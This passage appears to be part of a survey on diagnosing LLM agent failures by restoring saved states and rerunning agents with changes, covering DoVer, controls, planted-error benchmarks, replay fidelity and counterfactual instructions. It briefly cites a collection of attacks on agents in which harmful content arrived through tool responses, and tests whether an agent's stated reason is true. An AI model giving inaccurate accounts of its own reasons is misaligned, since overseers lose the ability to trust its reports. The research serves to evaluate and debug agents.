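| GAIA (easiest level) | 26 of 45 | 27.5% | 34.9% | 23.8% | 28.6% |
| GSMPlus (mathematics) | 214 of 2,400 | 49.0% | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |

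These results are encouraging, but they don't show how much the changes helped. DoVer compares the changed reruns with the original failure, not with unchanged reruns from the same point. The agents solved 91% of the mathematics problems at the first attempt, so some of the 214 failures may have been due to chance. Changed reruns also succeeded most often on the tasks that the agents found easiest, as one would expect if some of the successes came simply from trying again.

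Ma and colleagues compared DoVer with two methods that criticise the final answer and try to improve it. Neither rescued any of the 26 failed GAIA runs in the all-levels set. This suggests that going back to an earlier point helps, but an unchanged rerun would also go back, so the comparison doesn't show whether DoVer's changes help.

In the hospital example, the two-out-of-three rule could mislead the engineer. The change to the west storeroom, which succeeds 75% of the time, would pass about 84% of the time. But a change with no effect would also pass 22% of the time, because 30% of unchanged reruns succeed. If the engineer tried three such changes, the chance that at least one passed would be 52%.

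"Refuted" can also be too strong. If the delivery failed because of two separate mistakes, it might still fail when only one is corrected, even though the diagnosis of that mistake was right.

### Controls and planted errors

The remedy is to rerun the original action under the same conditions as the changed one, as the engineer did with the east storeroom. *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026) describes ReplayRCA, a method that does this and treats the original action as a placebo.

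*REFLECT*, by Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), also has controls. It adds a message correcting the suspected mistake to a recorded conversation and reruns the agent, according to *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026). For comparison, it uses placebo messages and puts corrections at the wrong step. The wrong-step control is useful because a correction that works equally well anywhere may simply contain helpful advice. However, the main reruns use a temperature of 0 and the controls use 0.2. Temperature controls how random the choice of tokens is, so part of any difference in results could come from the temperature and not the correction.

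*Who&When Pro* (2026), by Liu, Xi and colleagues, reverses the procedure by starting with a successful run, inserting an error at one step and letting the run continue. It keeps the result only if the run now fails. According to *ReCast* (2026), the collection contains 12,326 failed runs from 15 agent frameworks, each labelled with the agent, the step and one of 18 kinds of error. Because each error was inserted at a known step, the labels have a firmer basis than an annotator's opinion.

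But the planted errors can be too easy to find. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) examined the two agent systems in the collection that record their reasoning. A simple classifier that saw only one step at a time found the planted error in 95% to 100% of runs. GPT-4.1 found it in 58.8% of runs by one of those systems, which plays text games. The classifier was probably detecting something odd about the inserted text rather than working out what caused the failure. On another collection, a similar classifier did better than GPT-4.1 at finding planted errors but worse at finding natural ones.

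This makes high scores on such collections hard to interpret. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) leaves out Who&When Pro's single-agent runs because performance on them is close to the maximum, but a system that does well there might still do poorly on the late delivery. Some of the collection's labels could also be wrong by chance. If a successful run would fail 20% of the time when continued from the same point, even a harmless insertion would sometimes appear to cause a failure, unless the designers repeated the continuation.

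*Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) instead measures the value of the part of a run completed so far. In the hospital example, the engineer could continue the run many times from just before the choice of storeroom and many times from just after it. If the success rate fell from 70% to 30%, the choice would be a likely source of the trouble. She could learn this without thinking of a better action, though she would still need one to repair the agent.

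### What a rerun needs

The engineer's comparison requires restoring the situation the agent was in. Logs of what the agents wrote aren't enough, so Ma and colleagues had to run the tasks again to collect their own set of agent failures, with a saved state at every step. Rewinding a conversation also doesn't cancel a real booking or put medicine back on a shelf, so agents that send messages or spend money need a test copy of the systems they use.

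A saved state may be incomplete even when it looks complete. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested this in an environment whose tools fail at random. They saved 24 states and continued from them with a fixed program instead of a language model. Every restored copy matched its saved state exactly, but some continuations had different tool failures from the original run because the saved states omitted the current position in the sequence of random numbers that determined the failures. This happened for 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and for 20 when they failed 20% of the time.

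Five copies of each state always agreed with one another, so comparing copies would not have revealed the problem. When the researchers also restored the position in the random sequence, all 24 continuations matched the original run. The mismatch never changed the final result, because the program could retry a failed tool until it worked. A language model might have reacted to the failures differently, but the experiment didn't test that.

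Pakhomov and Nijkamp want researchers to report how closely restored runs match an unchanged original. The engineer can compare average results as long as restored deliveries succeed about as often as live ones, but she needs an exact match to replay one particular delivery, as ACTER replays a crash. An exact match may be impossible if another company runs the model. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent identical requests with the same random seed to one such service, they got four pairs of responses they could compare, and none matched.

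Rerunning the agent repeatedly helps distinguish the effect of a change from chance, but it takes many runs. Testing both storerooms took 40. Doing the same at each of ten steps would take 400, and the engineer would have to allow for the greater risk that one change looked good by luck.

A rerun also needs a test of success. The tasks used to test DoVer have known answers, but for a deployed agent, the only evidence of failure may be a user's complaint. A narrow test can lead to the wrong change. If the medicine in the west storeroom were close to its expiry date, that storeroom would still score better on a test that measured only the 15 minutes. Ma and colleagues measure partial progress by having a language model check up to five milestones, which gives more detail but depends on the model's judgement.

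### Checking a stated reason by changing what the agent reads

Pakhomov and Nijkamp mainly examine claims that an agent acted because of something in its history, such as an earlier mistake or a message from a tool. They argue that one can't tell from finished logs whether something caused the action or merely occurred alongside it. In a collection of attacks on agents, they found that the harmful content came through a response from an outside service in 84.9% of the unsafe runs, but also in 84.6% of the labelled tasks, so the first figure is not evidence of a special weakness.

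Their solution is to keep the state of the environment fixed, change only the history that the agent sees, and let the agent continue. A researcher can correct an error in the history, attribute the same words to a different source, substitute neutral text of the same length, or insert an error. In an experiment they cite, by Kuan-Yen Chen and colleagues (2026), models were more likely to explicitly correct a false claim when it seemed to come from a user, a tool or a memory than when the same words appeared as their own earlier thought. The correction rate rose by 23 to 93 percentage points.

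The hospital engineer could use this method to check the agent's statement that it chose the east storeroom because it was nearest. She would rerun the choice with the original distances and with the two distances swapped in the information the agent reads. If the agent chose east in 18 of 20 reruns with the original distances and in 17 of 20 with the swapped ones, distance would have had little effect, and the stated reason would be wrong or at least seriously incomplete. If it chose east in only 2 of the 20 swapped reruns, she would have good evidence for the stated reason.

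The result of this test is a counterfactual state explanation. Forcing the agent to choose the west storeroom would not have tested its stated reason. The two interventions can be hard to separate when an earlier action has changed the environment. If the engineer deleted a mistaken booking from the agent's history but left it in the booking system, the agent would face a combination that could not arise normally. She would have to restart from a point before the booking or delete it from both the history and the system.

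Pakhomov and Nijkamp have proposed their full standard but have not applied it to an agent. They also used language models to produce two classifications of 41 papers on agent failures. Only one paper in one classification, and three in the other, restored a working intermediate state and continued the same agent from there.

### Asking what another instruction would have led to

A user may also wonder whether she should have given the agent a different instruction. Farzaneh, D'Oro and Simeone (2026) answer this question in *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* for an agent that configures a mobile phone network. An operator types a request, such as a number of users and a level of traffic. The agent turns it into settings, the network runs, and the agent writes a report on speeds and delays.

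To estimate the report that another request would have produced, their method keeps the chance events of the original run as far as possible. For the agent, this is simple. At each step the software picks the token *v* with the highest value of

log P(*v*) + U(*v*),

where P is the model's probability for that token and U is a random number drawn for it. The system saves these random numbers and uses them again with the new request. A small change in the probabilities will then often leave the choice unchanged, whereas new random numbers could change it for no good reason.

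The network's chance events are harder to recover because nobody records them all. A neural network estimates them from the original settings and results, and a simulator uses these estimates to predict what would have happened under the new settings. The agent then writes a report on the predicted results.

In 100 test cases, GPT-4 judged which of three such reports was closest to the one the changed request would actually have produced. It chose the new method's report in 92 cases and the report from a plain rerun of the whole system with the changed request in the other 8. It never chose the report from a simulation that ignored the original run. The researchers could find the true report because their "real" network was itself a detailed simulation that they could rerun with the same random seed. This check would not be possible on a live network, and the simulator for a live network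 might be less accurate.

A single estimate can still be wrong, so Farzaneh and colleagues also generate sets of possible reports. They use past cases with known answers to decide how many reports to generate and which to keep. With a tolerance of 10%, for example, at least 90% of the sets should contain an acceptable report. This guarantee has a small, adjustable chance of failing, and it depends on new requests resembling the past ones. The operator also doesn't learn which report in the set is acceptable.

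This kind of prediction resembles a counterfactual state explanation, but because the instruction is the operator's own action, it works like an outcome explanation for her. It could help her write a better request even if it doesn't show whether the agent handled the original one well.

### Tests with people

People can also make these changes by hand. Ma and colleagues built DoVer on AGDebugger, a tool that lets a developer rewind a run, edit a message and continue. They also read through DoVer's inconclusive cases and found that the browsing agent could not jump to the bottom of a page or handle PDF files properly. After they fixed both problems, DoVer could solve three of the cases. Reruns led the developers to these faults, but the developers were experts on the system, and nobody tested whether they would have found the faults as quickly by asking the agents for reasons.

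None of the experiments described here compares the two kinds of explanation. Hong and Roth tested stated reasoning on people, as did Park and colleagues, but the models only answered questions or gave verdicts. The rerun experiments use agents that act, but they measure whether the agents recover or whether the replay is accurate, not whether a supervisor understands what went wrong. Ma and colleagues didn't test DoVer on agents in long-running everyday use, where tasks may have no known answer and failures may be harder to reproduce.
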